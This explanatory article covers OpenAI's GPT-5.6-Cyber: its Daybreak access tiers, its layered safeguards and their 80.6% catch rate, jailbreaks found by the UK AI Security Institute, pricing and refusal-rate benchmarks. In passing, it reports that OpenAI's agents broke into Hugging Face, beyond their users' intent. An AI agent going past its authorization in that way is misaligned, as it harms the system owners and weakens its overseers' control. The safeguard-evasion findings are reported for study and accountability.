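# GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI's Restricted Cybersecurity Model of August 2026

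## What GPT-5.6-Cyber is and where it came from

GPT-5.6-Cyber is a large language model for computer-security work that OpenAI released on 10 August 2026. OpenAI made it by further training GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship general-purpose model at the time. Only people and organisations that OpenAI has approved can use the model. They get access through Daybreak Red, the stricter of two access tiers in Daybreak, the company's cybersecurity programme.

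OpenAI's launch post, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), gives two aims for the extra training. OpenAI wanted a model that was better at a few specialist jobs, such as finding unreported flaws and combining several flaws into one working attack. Sol also turns down many legitimate requests from security professionals, and OpenAI trained the new model to turn down fewer of them. When GPT-5.6-Cyber outperforms Sol, either greater ability or fewer refusals could be the reason, because the user gets no result whether a model declines a task or cannot do it.

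Customers had been complaining about refusals, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading AI models. It also noted that OpenAI had delayed its next model, Astra, only days earlier, after Astra reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. The timing was a little awkward, because the company was holding one model back over what it could do to computer systems while loosening the restrictions on another. The two decisions are consistent if, as OpenAI maintained, the less restricted model is weaker and goes to far fewer people.

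### Flaws, exploits and who is asking

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets an outsider do something the owner never allowed, such as read another customer's records or run a program on somebody else's machine. Most bugs are not vulnerabilities. An exploit is working code that takes advantage of a vulnerability.

Turning a flaw into an exploit can take a lot of skilled labour. A newly found flaw often only crashes the program. The researcher then has to turn the crash into something controllable, such as the ability to read or overwrite a chosen piece of memory. Practitioners call these abilities primitives and build exploits from them. A small exploit written only to demonstrate that a flaw is real is called a proof of concept.

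An attacker often needs more than one flaw. A web browser, for example, runs each page's code inside a sandbox, which is meant to keep that code from touching the rest of the computer. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the part of the browser that runs the code controls the inside of the sandbox and little else, and needs a second flaw, in the sandbox itself, to get out. An exploit chain is a series of exploits like these, in which each one uses the access gained by the one before.

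A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, and so has had zero days to fix. After the maker publishes a fix, the flaw still endangers every machine that has not been updated, but defenders know what to look for. Finding a zero-day and writing an exploit for a published flaw are separate skills, and a model may be good at one but mediocre at the other.

Defenders also need exploits. A company that has installed a fix may want to attack its own server to check that the fix works, and a software maker will act faster on a reported flaw if the researcher includes a proof of concept. This work is dual-use because a criminal would ask for the same code, possibly in the same words.

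OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) illustrated the problem by comparing how one generation of models responded to the same requests at different levels of access. The first request was for a proof of concept for a published flaw in React Server Components, a widely used web technology. GPT-5.5 with its normal safeguards either had the chat flagged or offered harmless substitutes, such as a scanner that checks which version a site runs. With the safeguards relaxed for a verified defender, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable practice server to try it on. The second request was to run the exploit against a live site. GPT-5.5 declined even with relaxed safeguards, while the specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber built the tool and tried it on a local test service. OpenAI chose these examples itself, so they show how it meant the access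 levels to work but don't establish how reliably they did.

OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) explains this arrangement by arguing that risk depends on the user, the evidence that the user is trustworthy, and the level of access, as well as on the model itself. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July post announcing the general release of the company's new models, went further. It argued that blocking too much also creates a security risk, because defenders stop testing and patching while attackers continue with other models, including open-source ones, and with the tools they already had.

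That argument is stronger the better the attackers' alternatives are. They have plenty of alternatives for routine work, so refusing to explain a published flaw mostly inconveniences honest users. The argument is weaker for the advanced work that GPT-5.6-Cyber is meant for, because defenders would have little need for a special model if freely available ones could do that work equally well. It therefore supports loose rules for ordinary security questions much better than it supports wide release of the strongest model, and OpenAI did keep GPT-5.6-Cyber behind an approval process.

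### Two layers that can stop a request

A security request to GPT-5.6 Sol can fail in two quite different places: inside the model, or in the machinery around it.

The inner layer is Sol's training to refuse certain requests. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for the model family, describes which requests these are. Sol may help with security education, debugging and searches for flaws that a human leads. It is trained to refuse to develop advanced malware, and also to refuse some work that has legitimate uses, such as long autonomous hunts for vulnerabilities and chained attacks on other people's live systems. Because this behaviour is trained into the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, no administrator can switch it off for a trusted customer. OpenAI has to train another model to get one that refuses less, which is why GPT-5.6-Cyber is a separate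 product and not a setting on Sol.

System-level safeguards make up the outer layer. They work in stages:

- While Sol is writing an answer, small programs called activation classifiers watch the patterns of activity inside the model. If a pattern suggests that harmful text may be coming, the system pauses the answer and runs a separate check, then either blocks the text or lets it continue.
- A fast topical classifier also scans every conversation. It settles only whether the subject is a sensitive one, such as cybersecurity, and passes on whatever it flags.
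- A second language model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, then sorts the flagged answer into a list of threat types and blocks it if the type is high-risk.
- Over a longer period, OpenAI's systems look at the whole account. Repeated attempts to build exploit chains, for example, can lead to a review, tighter restrictions or a ban.

For customers outside the trusted-access programme, these safeguards block large-scale vulnerability research by AI agents and the development of chained exploits. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to do roughly these tasks.

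Neither layer is fully reliable. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the scanning system caught 80.6% of the high-risk cybersecurity material. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tried to break Sol's safeguards over several rounds. Each time, often within hours, it found universal jailbreaks, meaning single tricks that work across many forbidden requests. The institute had help that a real attacker would lack, including the exact wording of the policy and access to the safety reasoner's reasoning. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks it was told about, but the institute expected to find more like them.

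The safeguards also block legitimate users. OpenAI reported that Sol's safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, and conceded that this would cause friction for harmless users. The figure does not separate attacks from honest work that resembled them, so it is evidence that the filter is stricter, but not necessarily more accurate.

The two layers explain the two Daybreak tiers. Daybreak Blue, the broader tier, gives approved defenders Sol without the system-level blocks, though OpenAI still monitors how they use it. Sol keeps its trained refusals, and OpenAI says it will still decline, for example, to test live production systems. Daybreak Red provides the differently trained model, which completed 95% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's own refusal test.

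### The line of models before it

OpenAI had been adding safeguards to its general models before it began making more permissive ones for specialists. It introduced cybersecurity-specific safety training with GPT-5.2, then added further safeguards with GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. In February 2026 it launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme in which individuals could verify their identity to be blocked less often, and a small number of organisations got more permissive models.

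The first model in the line with "Cyber" in its name was GPT-5.4-Cyber, launched on 14 April 2026. OpenAI described it as a version of GPT-5.4 that was less likely to refuse legitimate security work and had some new abilities. The main one was binary reverse engineering, which means analysing finished programs without their source code. Analysts use it to study malware, whose source code is not published. OpenAI gave the model to customers in the highest tiers of Trusted Access, and anyone already in the programme could request it by offering further proof of being a legitimate defender. Competition may have influenced the date. SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's rival Anthropic had unveiled its own restricted model, Mythos, just a week earlier.

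OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later in April and opened a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May, for defenders responsible for critical infrastructure. This time it did not claim that the cyber model was more skilled. The preview was "primarily trained to be more permissive", and OpenAI warned that it would not beat the ordinary GPT-5.5 on every security test. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026), however, cited an unnamed source who put GPT-5.5-Cyber roughly level with Mythos. Both accounts can be true, since recent tests had already placed the ordinary GPT-5.5 close behind Mythos, and a more permissive version would still be strong.

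OpenAI launched Daybreak on 11 May, four days after that preview. Its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), announced the launch on X in a post stamped 9:34 p.m. that day, and a post from OpenAI's account that appears in Tech Edition's *OpenAI launches Daybreak cybersecurity initiative to rival Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* bears the same date. Press accounts disagree about the day, possibly because of time zones; Turner (2026), in *OpenAI Brings Frontier AI Models to Cyber Defence With Daybreak*, gives 12 May.

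At launch, Daybreak was more a new package than a new model. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches Daybreak to take on Anthropic’s Mythos in cyber defence* (2026) lists three variants of GPT-5.5 and Codex Security, a tool that scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and proposes fixes. Daybreak continued to use Trusted Access for Cyber to vet users.

Daniel Alabi, an assistant professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of Illinois, thought the package mattered more than the scores. He said in Grainger College of Engineering's *OpenAI's Daybreak Bets on Agentic Cyber Defense* (2026) that GPT-5.5-Cyber seemed more useful for multi-step work: finding a bug, proposing a patch, running the tests, interpreting the failures and trying again. A refusal partway through ruins the whole sequence, so greater permissiveness alone could plausibly produce the improvement he described.

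OpenAI released the full GPT-5.5-Cyber on 22 June. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) calls the May version a "permissive-only preview" and presents the new one as both more permissive and more capable. The main evidence was a score of 85.6% on CyberGym, against 81.8% for GPT-5.5. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports 83.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. CyberGym measures whether an AI agent can reproduce flaws that are already documented. A high score shows that the agent can trace a known flaw through unfamiliar code and trigger it, but does not directly show whether it can find unknown flaws (zero-days). The lead over GPT-5.5 was also only 3.8 percentage points, a modest gain from specialist training.

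Four days later, on 26 June, OpenAI opened a limited preview of its next generation of models, the GPT-5.6 family. It has three members: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper model for everyday work; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the US government had asked the company to start with a small group of trusted partners, and OpenAI complied but objected to making this the long-term default. The models became generally available on 9 July.

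OpenAI called Sol its strongest cybersecurity model so far, although Sol had no specialist security training like that of the Cyber models. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, it found bugs and exploit primitives but did not produce a complete exploit chain by itself. OpenAI concluded that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at completing an attack, and rated its cyber capability High, the lower of the two thresholds in its risk framework. OpenAI also reports a CyberGym score of 83.6% for Sol, but only as the baseline for a jailbreak experiment. If the set-ups are comparable, the new general model had closed nearly half of the specialist model's lead over GPT-5.5 within weeks.

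OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber on this base, which helps explain why its claims in August were limited. In the launch post, OpenAI promises improvement only on "several specialized cybersecurity tasks" and devotes at least as much space to refusals. Researchers had told OpenAI that they kept running into refusals even with the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber.

It is unclear whether GPT-5.6-Cyber was built on the July or August version of GPT-5.6 Sol. On 6 August, four days before the Cyber release, OpenAI put an updated Sol into ChatGPT and left the July version in Codex, its coding product, and in ChatGPT Work. The system card for the update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), distinguishes the two versions by month, but the launch post for GPT-5.6-Cyber names only "GPT‑5.6 Sol" as the base.

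### Price and specification

OpenAI charges for its models by the token, a unit of text somewhat shorter than an English word on average. OpenAI's developer page, *GPT-5.6 Cyber*, lists the model at $12.50 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. The same page lists GPT-5.5 at $5 for input. GPT-5.5's output price of $30 is inferred from a remark by Altman, reported in gihyo.jp's *OpenAI GPT-5.6ファミリーを限定プレビュー* (2026), that Sol cost the same as GPT-5.5. Sol was then priced at $5 for input and $30 for output, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* shows that it has since become cheaper. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists GPT-5.5's context window.

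| | GPT-5.6-Cyber | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, per million tokens | $12.50 | $5 at launch, later $4 | $5 |
| Output, per million tokens | $75 | $30 at launch, later $20 | $30 |
| Context window, in tokens | 400,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,050,000 |
| Longest output, in tokens | 128,000 | 128,000 | 128,000 |

The specialist model therefore costs two and a half times as much per token as GPT-5.5. A job that reads 200,000 tokens of code and writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning and results costs $6.25, compared with $2.50 on GPT-5.5. The real gap is probably wider, because OpenAI notes that GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to reason longer than Sol and so uses more tokens. Rereading the same code is less expensive, since input that the system has already stored costs $1.25 per million tokens, a tenth of the normal rate.

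The context window is the amount of text a model can work with at once, and GPT-5.6-Cyber's is much smaller than Sol's. OpenAI does not explain the difference. *Daybreak Red*, OpenAI's documentation for the access tier, divides the 400,000-token window into at most 272,000 tokens of input and 128,000 of output. Large software projects are many times longer than that, so an agent searching one for flaws has to read it in pieces and keep notes, and it can miss a flaw that arises from two distant parts of the code. Sol has the same problem, but only with larger projects.

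GPT-5.6-Cyber's training data ends on 16 February 2026, the same knowledge cutoff as Sol's, so the model has no built-in knowledge of vulnerabilities that came to light in the six months before its release. It can look them up with web search. Other supported tools let it search files, run code, type commands on a machine hosted by OpenAI, edit source files, operate a graphical desktop, and connect to outside software through MCP, a common standard for linking models to tools. The model accepts text and images and produces text. Customers cannot fine-tune it (train it further on their own data).

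Developers can call the model by its own name or by the alias `gpt-daybreak-red-latest`, which pointed to GPT-5.6-Cyber in the tier's documentation. OpenAI can switch the alias to a newer model at any time, so a team repeating an earlier test on the same model needs to use the model's own name.

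## Who may use the model, for what, and under which conditions

A request to GPT-5.6-Cyber will fail unless OpenAI has approved the developer's organisation and an administrator there has switched on access. The rules come from OpenAI's launch post, help pages and developer documentation, and several changed between August and the end of November 2026. These documents are good evidence of what OpenAI asks of its customers, but much weaker evidence of how strictly it checks.

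### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

The two tiers divide security work roughly by how closely it resembles a real attack. Blue is for everyday defence, such as analysing malware or responding to a break-in. Red adds penetration testing, a simulated attack that a system's owner commissions to find weak points. It also covers red teaming, a broader exercise in which testers imitate a real adversary and the owner learns whether anybody notices. OpenAI offered one main model in each tier at launch and was listing several more by late November.

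| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| Main model in August | GPT-5.6 Sol without the system-level blocks | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Models by late November | Fewer refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with a further approval; fewer refusals on general models, including the newest |
| Work OpenAI lists | Sorting reported vulnerabilities by urgency, code review, malware analysis, writing rules that detect attacks, incident response, checking patches | Authorized penetration testing, red teaming, developing and validating exploits, controlled vulnerability research |
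| OpenAI's advice | The starting point for most security teams | For teams whose authorized work includes advanced research, exploits or red teaming |
| Who can apply | Individuals, companies and governments | Companies only |

In August, OpenAI also listed finding vulnerabilities under Blue. The November list for Blue mentions sorting vulnerabilities but not finding them, and vulnerability research appears under Red. The wording may have changed more than the policy, since Blue customers can still use Sol to review code, and a good review finds flaws.

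The change in which models Blue covers matters more. In August, Blue covered OpenAI's flagship, but by late November OpenAI was giving customers with only Blue its newer general models, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with the standard safeguards. These customers have to choose between the newest models with those safeguards and earlier models that block less. OpenAI said it was working on extending the looser version of Astra to Blue. Until it does, a company may need Red even if it has no interest in GPT-5.6-Cyber.

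### How OpenAI admits a customer

Any employee can start a company's application form, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. OpenAI may ask about the organisation's security expertise, its planned work and the account it expects to use. Individuals can apply only for the Blue tier and must be at least 18. The launch post was broader, describing both tiers as available to approved individuals and organisations. Some individuals have Red access as an exception, but independent researchers cannot apply for it directly.

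The next step is identity verification. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, Persona, an outside verification firm, emails the contact named on the company's form to complete a "Know Your Business" check, which verifies the company's identity. OpenAI then makes its own assessment and decides whether the organisation qualifies for Blue, Red or both. It considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. The last criterion is vague, but it probably favours applicants whose work protects many other people, such as the maker of a popular database over a small clinic. A commercial contract with OpenAI does not guarantee approval.

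The launch post also lists legal attestations, which are formal statements the customer can later be held accountable for, and restrictions to approved uses. Every approved customer must accept OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy, which treats dual-use work as abuse if the user has malicious intent, lacks authorization, or goes beyond the authorization granted. A tester with permission to attack one server breaks the policy by attacking the server next to it, even with identical code. OpenAI cannot tell from the code who owns the second server, so it depends heavily on the customer's honesty.

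At launch, customers needed approval for Red and, according to an August version of OpenAI's troubleshooting page, an entitlement for the specific model. Customers that already had GPT-5.5-Cyber needed a separate approval for Red.

Even then, Daybreak is off by default. An account owner has to enable it for particular employees or for a particular API project, which is a separately managed space for software that calls OpenAI's models. Codex users then have their own setting, which is also off by default. Organisations must enforce single sign-on wherever they use Red, so that employees log in through the company's central system and lose access when the company closes their accounts.

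OpenAI monitors customers after it admits them. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* reported that organisations in Red would be closely monitored and supervised. In the launch post, OpenAI gave little detail beyond promising better monitoring within weeks. Some business customers have an arrangement called Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI does not store their requests or the model's answers. Daybreak customers who want this have to arrange it separately.

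### Hardware keys and a verification error

OpenAI announced at launch that individual Daybreak accounts would need hardware security keys from 1 September 2026, but later gave existing users until 1 October. A hardware key is a small device that uses a stored secret to prove who is signing in, so a thief who has only the password cannot get in.

As of November, OpenAI accepts only security keys with current certification under FIDO2, an industry standard for secure sign-in. It must be impossible to copy the secret off the key, and the key must be able to prove to OpenAI which model of key it is. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager does not qualify. Users must also turn on Advanced Account Security, which disables passwords and text-message codes. Anyone who loses every sign-in method and every recovery key may lose the account permanently.

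These precautions protect fewer GPT-5.6-Cyber users than the launch post might suggest, because they apply to individual accounts and individuals normally get only Blue. OpenAI's onboarding guide requires organisations with Red to use single sign-on. It does not mention hardware keys, though a company can require its own staff to use them.

OpenAI has also had to correct at least one technical fault in the verification process. It withdrew Blue access from the affected individual accounts and told users who received its notice to apply again. It apologised but did not say what the fault was or how many people it affected. In August, applicants who failed verification could not retry or appeal. By November some could try again, but support staff still could not overturn a decision or explain the checks behind it.

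### What approval does not allow

Customers may use GPT-5.6-Cyber only on systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. They may not resell their access, pass outsiders' requests to the model, or build the model into anything their own customers use. For example, a software company can use the model to search its own product for flaws, but cannot let that product's users query the model through a chat window.

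Even after approval, a Red customer can run into a system-level block or a refusal by the model itself, and OpenAI sometimes sends a request to a fallback model. OpenAI gives ambiguity as one possible cause. A customer who thinks OpenAI has blocked plainly defensive work can report it to support, with a short description that leaves out secrets and the targets of any exploit.

### Precautions that OpenAI requires and those it only recommends

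OpenAI's advice on running the model safely is mostly optional. Its launch post and onboarding guide separate the measures roughly as follows:

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Verify the identity of the person or company | Required |
| Stay within systems and actions that the owner has authorized | Required |
| Use a hardware security key | Required for individual accounts |
| Enforce single sign-on | Required for organisations using Red |
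| Work in an isolated environment, away from sensitive production systems and the open internet | Recommended |
| Turn on auto-review of the agent's actions in Codex | Strongly encouraged |
| Specify the authorized systems and actions, and enforce the limits with permission settings | Recommended |
| Add human oversight for higher-risk work | Recommended |

Auto-review evaluates any action that a Codex agent tries to take outside its sandbox, and can block the action beforehand if it carries a significant risk of destruction. OpenAI was encouraging customers to switch to auto-review from full-access mode through default settings and interface changes, but it did not remove full-access mode. Organisations can also write their own review policy, which is sensible for unusual work, although a badly written policy could allow actions that the standard one would block.

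Customers must stay within the scope of their authorization, but writing that scope as a specification that software can enforce is only good practice. A customer could keep the list of permitted servers in a contract and never give it to the agent. The onboarding guide is firmer about human oversight, telling customers to keep people involved in high-impact findings and fixes and to name a reviewer before the first job starts.

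Most of the compulsory measures are meant to keep the wrong people from getting access. They do less to stop an agent from going further than an honest user intended, as OpenAI's own agents did when they broke into Hugging Face a few weeks before the launch. (GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved.) To prevent such overreach, OpenAI relies largely on the model's training and on precautions that are optional for customers.

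### Security vendors and the meaning of "restricted"

OpenAI makes a large exception to its ban on using the model to serve outside customers, for security companies in its partner programme. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes the programme, which OpenAI expanded on the day it released the model. The 16 named partners include consultancies such as Accenture and IBM and technology firms such as CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks. They can use Blue or Red in security products, managed services and work for individual clients.

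OpenAI approves the partner, and the partner agrees the limits of the job with the client and reviews the findings. The client never gets an account for the underlying model. OpenAI says that safeguards "can include" identity checks, a defined scope, logging, monitoring and human oversight, depending on the work. Safeguards could therefore differ considerably between partners.

OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* describes two arrangements under the programme, which OpenAI was calling by that name by December. In a product integration, the vendor builds the model into a narrow task and shows the customer selected results. In a managed service, the vendor's trained staff operate the model and give the customer the outcome. Sophos, for instance, uses OpenAI's cyber models to check whether an attacker could follow a suspected route into a customer's systems, and its analysts review the proposed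 fixes. Palo Alto Networks does similar work in a service that looks for exposed systems and tests whether they are exploitable. OpenAI describes projects at 16 companies, 11 of which it had not named in the August announcement.

"Restricted" refers to who can give GPT-5.6-Cyber instructions. The model may still examine many other organisations' systems, since one approved vendor can serve many customers. This is mostly good for defenders, because a company with no security researchers can still benefit from the model's work. But it also moves part of the vetting to the vendors. Someone who falsely claimed to own a system could try to order a test of it from a vendor, and OpenAI would depend on the vendor to notice.

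*OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models* (Ticong, 2026) advised service providers to state in contracts which systems they may test and who can authorize advanced actions, and to keep enough records to reconstruct what the model did. These precautions are normal for a human penetration tester and more important for an agent that can take many actions in an hour.

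OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) announced on 11 August that customers could also use both tiers through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. They still need OpenAI's approval first, under the same entry rules.

### A hospital and a penetration-testing firm

Suppose a hospital's small security team wants to find out what a suspicious email attachment does, sort a long list of reported vulnerabilities, and check that a patch to the patient-records server works. These are all Blue tasks. The hospital would apply as an organisation, pass the business check, and enable Blue for the security team in a project used only for internal work. It could not connect the same project to a chatbot for patients.

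The team might also want to know whether an attacker could get from the guest wireless network to the patient records. Finding out requires a penetration test of live systems, which Sol will refuse under Blue. The hospital could apply for Red, but GPT-5.6-Cyber would not supply the judgement needed to attack a working hospital network without breaking it. Ticong warned service providers without offensive-security specialists against treating Red as a shortcut, and the same advice applies to a hospital. Hiring an approved partner is probably better. If another company hosts the records, the hospital also needs that company's permission before anyone tests them.

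The onboarding guide limits ordinary Daybreak access to internal security work and expressly excludes security services offered to outsiders. Taken literally, this would let a penetration-testing firm use Red to attack its own network but not a client's, even though OpenAI lists the firm's whole business under the Red tier. The client's written permission would not lift this restriction, although it satisfies the separate rule about testing systems that belong to someone else.

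For client work, the firm needs the partner programme, which covers penetration testing. It would have to apply, discuss its plans with OpenAI, and build and test the service with OpenAI's engineers. OpenAI does not guarantee a place or a timetable. Large consultancies can wait more easily than a firm of five people, although the small firm may be just as skilled. Ordinary Red access is better suited to a bank or software company with its own red team.

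### Should OpenAI and Anthropic choose which defenders get the tools?

The partner programme gives OpenAI influence over competition between security companies as well as over hackers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued in June that selective access had created a new centre of power. Security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now they also compete on access to models. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for its restricted Mythos Preview. Axios also pointed out that selective access lets the AI companies limit dangerous capabilities while making money from them. Outsiders have more reason to check a safety rule when the company that set it benefits financially, though the rule may still be a good one.

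Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reported that high costs and constantly changing access rules made it nearly impossible for small and medium-sized businesses to use the most advanced American models consistently. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter, quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. They named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. If they are right, a hospital that waits months for approval to use the model will lose most of its time to prepare.

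OpenAI says it wants access to be broad. In April, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), the company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, and to make its tools as widely available as it could while preventing misuse. It later made "democratizing cyber defense" the first of five pillars in its cybersecurity action plan. OpenAI committed $10 million in API credits to cyber defence when the access programme began, according to its *Trusted Access for Cyber*. Critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers can request subsidised access through OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, but OpenAI guarantees neither funding nor access to a model.

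This addresses the complaint about cost better than the complaint about power. Credits help a hospital only if OpenAI has approved it, and a rejected applicant cannot appeal to anyone outside OpenAI. The broader access is also mainly to Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber itself is open only to companies. However, experts told Axios that defending against AI-driven attacks does not require the most advanced models. If they are right, most defenders lose little by having Blue, and the objection matters mainly to specialists who compete in the kind of work Red does.

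The two companies may no longer be the only ones deciding who gets access. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* relays a CNBC report that the Trump administration must now approve the partner lists of Daybreak and of Glasswing, Anthropic's counterpart. The White House calls participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources dispute that. Government approval would weaken the companies' control over access, but it would not obviously help a small firm that neither the companies nor the government has heard of.

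### Wider access by November, and a new network rule

By November OpenAI had dropped the extra requirement for GPT-5.6-Cyber, and every organisation in Red was eligible for it. OpenAI introduced the model's successor, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders* (2026), the new model went first to a select group of Red customers, and OpenAI said it would extend access to the rest. OpenAI has closed GPT-5.5-Cyber to new customers and will remove it from the API on 1 February 2027. GPT-5.6-Cyber is therefore the standard specialist model for Red customers still waiting for GPT-6 Cyber.

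By default, OpenAI also rejects API requests for GPT-6 Cyber from internet addresses that are not on an approved list. Software identifies itself to OpenAI with an API key, a secret string of characters. A thief who copies the key cannot use it from an unlisted network, but an intruder already inside the customer's network could.

OpenAI applies the address rule to GPT-6 Cyber, and it tells customers to check their address only when troubleshooting that model. A stolen key for GPT-5.6-Cyber would presumably work from anywhere, unless the customer had set its own limits.

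## How often the model answers: OpenAI's refusal test

GPT-5.6-Cyber still refuses some requests from approved customers, and OpenAI built an internal test, the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate, to measure how many. The test's requests cover exploit chains, authentication bypass (getting past a login or other identity check), privilege escalation (going from an ordinary user's rights on a machine to an administrator's) and other advanced work that OpenAI does not list.

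The score is the share of requests that a model completes. In its launch post, OpenAI says the test measures how often models "will respond", so an answer of any quality seems to count as completing the request. OpenAI ran every model at the highest reasoning level it offers to the public.

| Model and access | Completed | Not completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% | 5.0% |
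| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, normal safeguards | 1.5% | 98.5% |

### Why a separate model was needed

The old cyber model did not complete 42.7% of the requests, compared with 5.0% for the new one.

The difference is larger for long jobs. If a job involves five requests like these, and the model has the same independent chance of answering each, GPT-5.5-Cyber would answer all five about 6% of the time and GPT-5.6-Cyber about 77%. These numbers are only rough, because a model that declines one step of an attack will probably decline similar steps. But they help explain why researchers complained about GPT-5.5-Cyber even though it answered more than half of their requests.

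The two results for Sol show why OpenAI trained another model. Removing the system-level safeguards through Daybreak Blue raised Sol's completion rate on these requests only from 1.5% to 2.0%, still 93 points below GPT-5.6-Cyber's. Sol's training to refuse such requests was therefore nearly the whole obstacle.

The filters may be more effective than this result suggests, because they can only block answers that the model would otherwise give, and Sol would have given hardly any. Taken at face value, the figures imply that the filters stopped about a quarter of those answers. The same filters might block most of GPT-5.6-Cyber's answers, but OpenAI did not report a result for that combination.

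Sol is unlikely to have lacked the skill, because with the same Blue access it built working exploits in one of OpenAI's capability benchmarks. That result also suggests that Sol's refusals depend on the wording of a request and the setting, as well as the subject. A benchmark sets a task in a controlled environment, which may resemble legitimate work more than a bare request for attack code does.

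### How many requests, and which ones?

OpenAI did not say how many requests the test contains. If it gave each model the same number and scored every answer as either complete or incomplete, the test had at least 199 requests, the smallest number that fits all four rounded percentages. With 199 requests, Sol would have answered three with its normal safeguards and four without them, so the half-point gain would be a single answer. The two cyber models would differ by 75 answers, far too many to attribute to chance.

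A bigger problem is that the launch post does not explain how OpenAI chose the requests. If OpenAI collected requests that Sol had already refused, Sol would score close to zero however helpful it was elsewhere. Sol's 1.5% therefore does not show how often it helps with security work in general, much of which OpenAI trained it to do. OpenAI also does not say how closely the test resembled GPT-5.6-Cyber's training material. If the two were very similar, the model may refuse more often on less familiar requests from customers.

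OpenAI also has not reported results from a matching test of requests that the model should refuse. A model that helped everyone, including obvious criminals, would score 100% on the existing test. Without those results, it is hard to say whether 95% is better than, say, 85%. The remaining 5% might be sensible refusals of requests that go too far, or the same kind of mistaken refusals that annoyed users of the earlier model.

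One important case is a user who lies about having permission. OpenAI could test this by giving the model the same technical task twice, once with the owner's consent and once with signs that the consent was false, and counting how often the model stopped. OpenAI published no such result at launch, but it promised a system card with further evaluations.

### OpenAI's side-by-side example

In an example from the launch post, a user asks all four configurations for a complete program that gets around an operating system's protection for stored secrets and reads data saved by a web browser. GPT-5.6-Cyber starts to describe a method. GPT-5.5-Cyber refuses, and so does Sol, with or without its system-level safeguards.

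The request is dual-use. A thief could use the stolen data to get into somebody's accounts, while a red team could imitate the theft to test whether a company would notice. The published request doesn't say who owns the computer or why the user wants the program, but GPT-5.6-Cyber answered it. At least in this case, the model did not need the user to claim authorization.

OpenAI quotes only a few words of each response, which is prudent, but readers cannot tell whether GPT-5.6-Cyber went on to produce a working program. The example is good evidence that the models differ in what they will attempt, but it shows almost nothing about the quality of the result.

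### Mistaking the 95% for a success rate

OpenAI's launch post suggests that the 95% figure counts how often the model answers. If so, a model could get the same score by writing exploits that don't work. The headline of VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6-Cyber with reduced refusals, 95% completion on advanced cybersecurity tasks* could lead readers to think that the model succeeds at 95% of difficult hacking jobs.

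OpenAI is partly responsible for the confusion, since "completion rate" sounds like a measure of finished work. Other accounts were more careful. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* said the test tracked how often each model agrees to handle a request, and Penligent, a security vendor, warned against reading the figure as a hacking success rate.

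A blog post from the security company Strike made a different mistake when it compared the 95% with 1.5% for "the previous model". The 1.5% is the score for Sol, the general-purpose model. The previous cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, scored 57.3%. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered about 63 times as many of these requests as ordinary Sol, but only about 1.7 times as many as GPT-5.5-Cyber.

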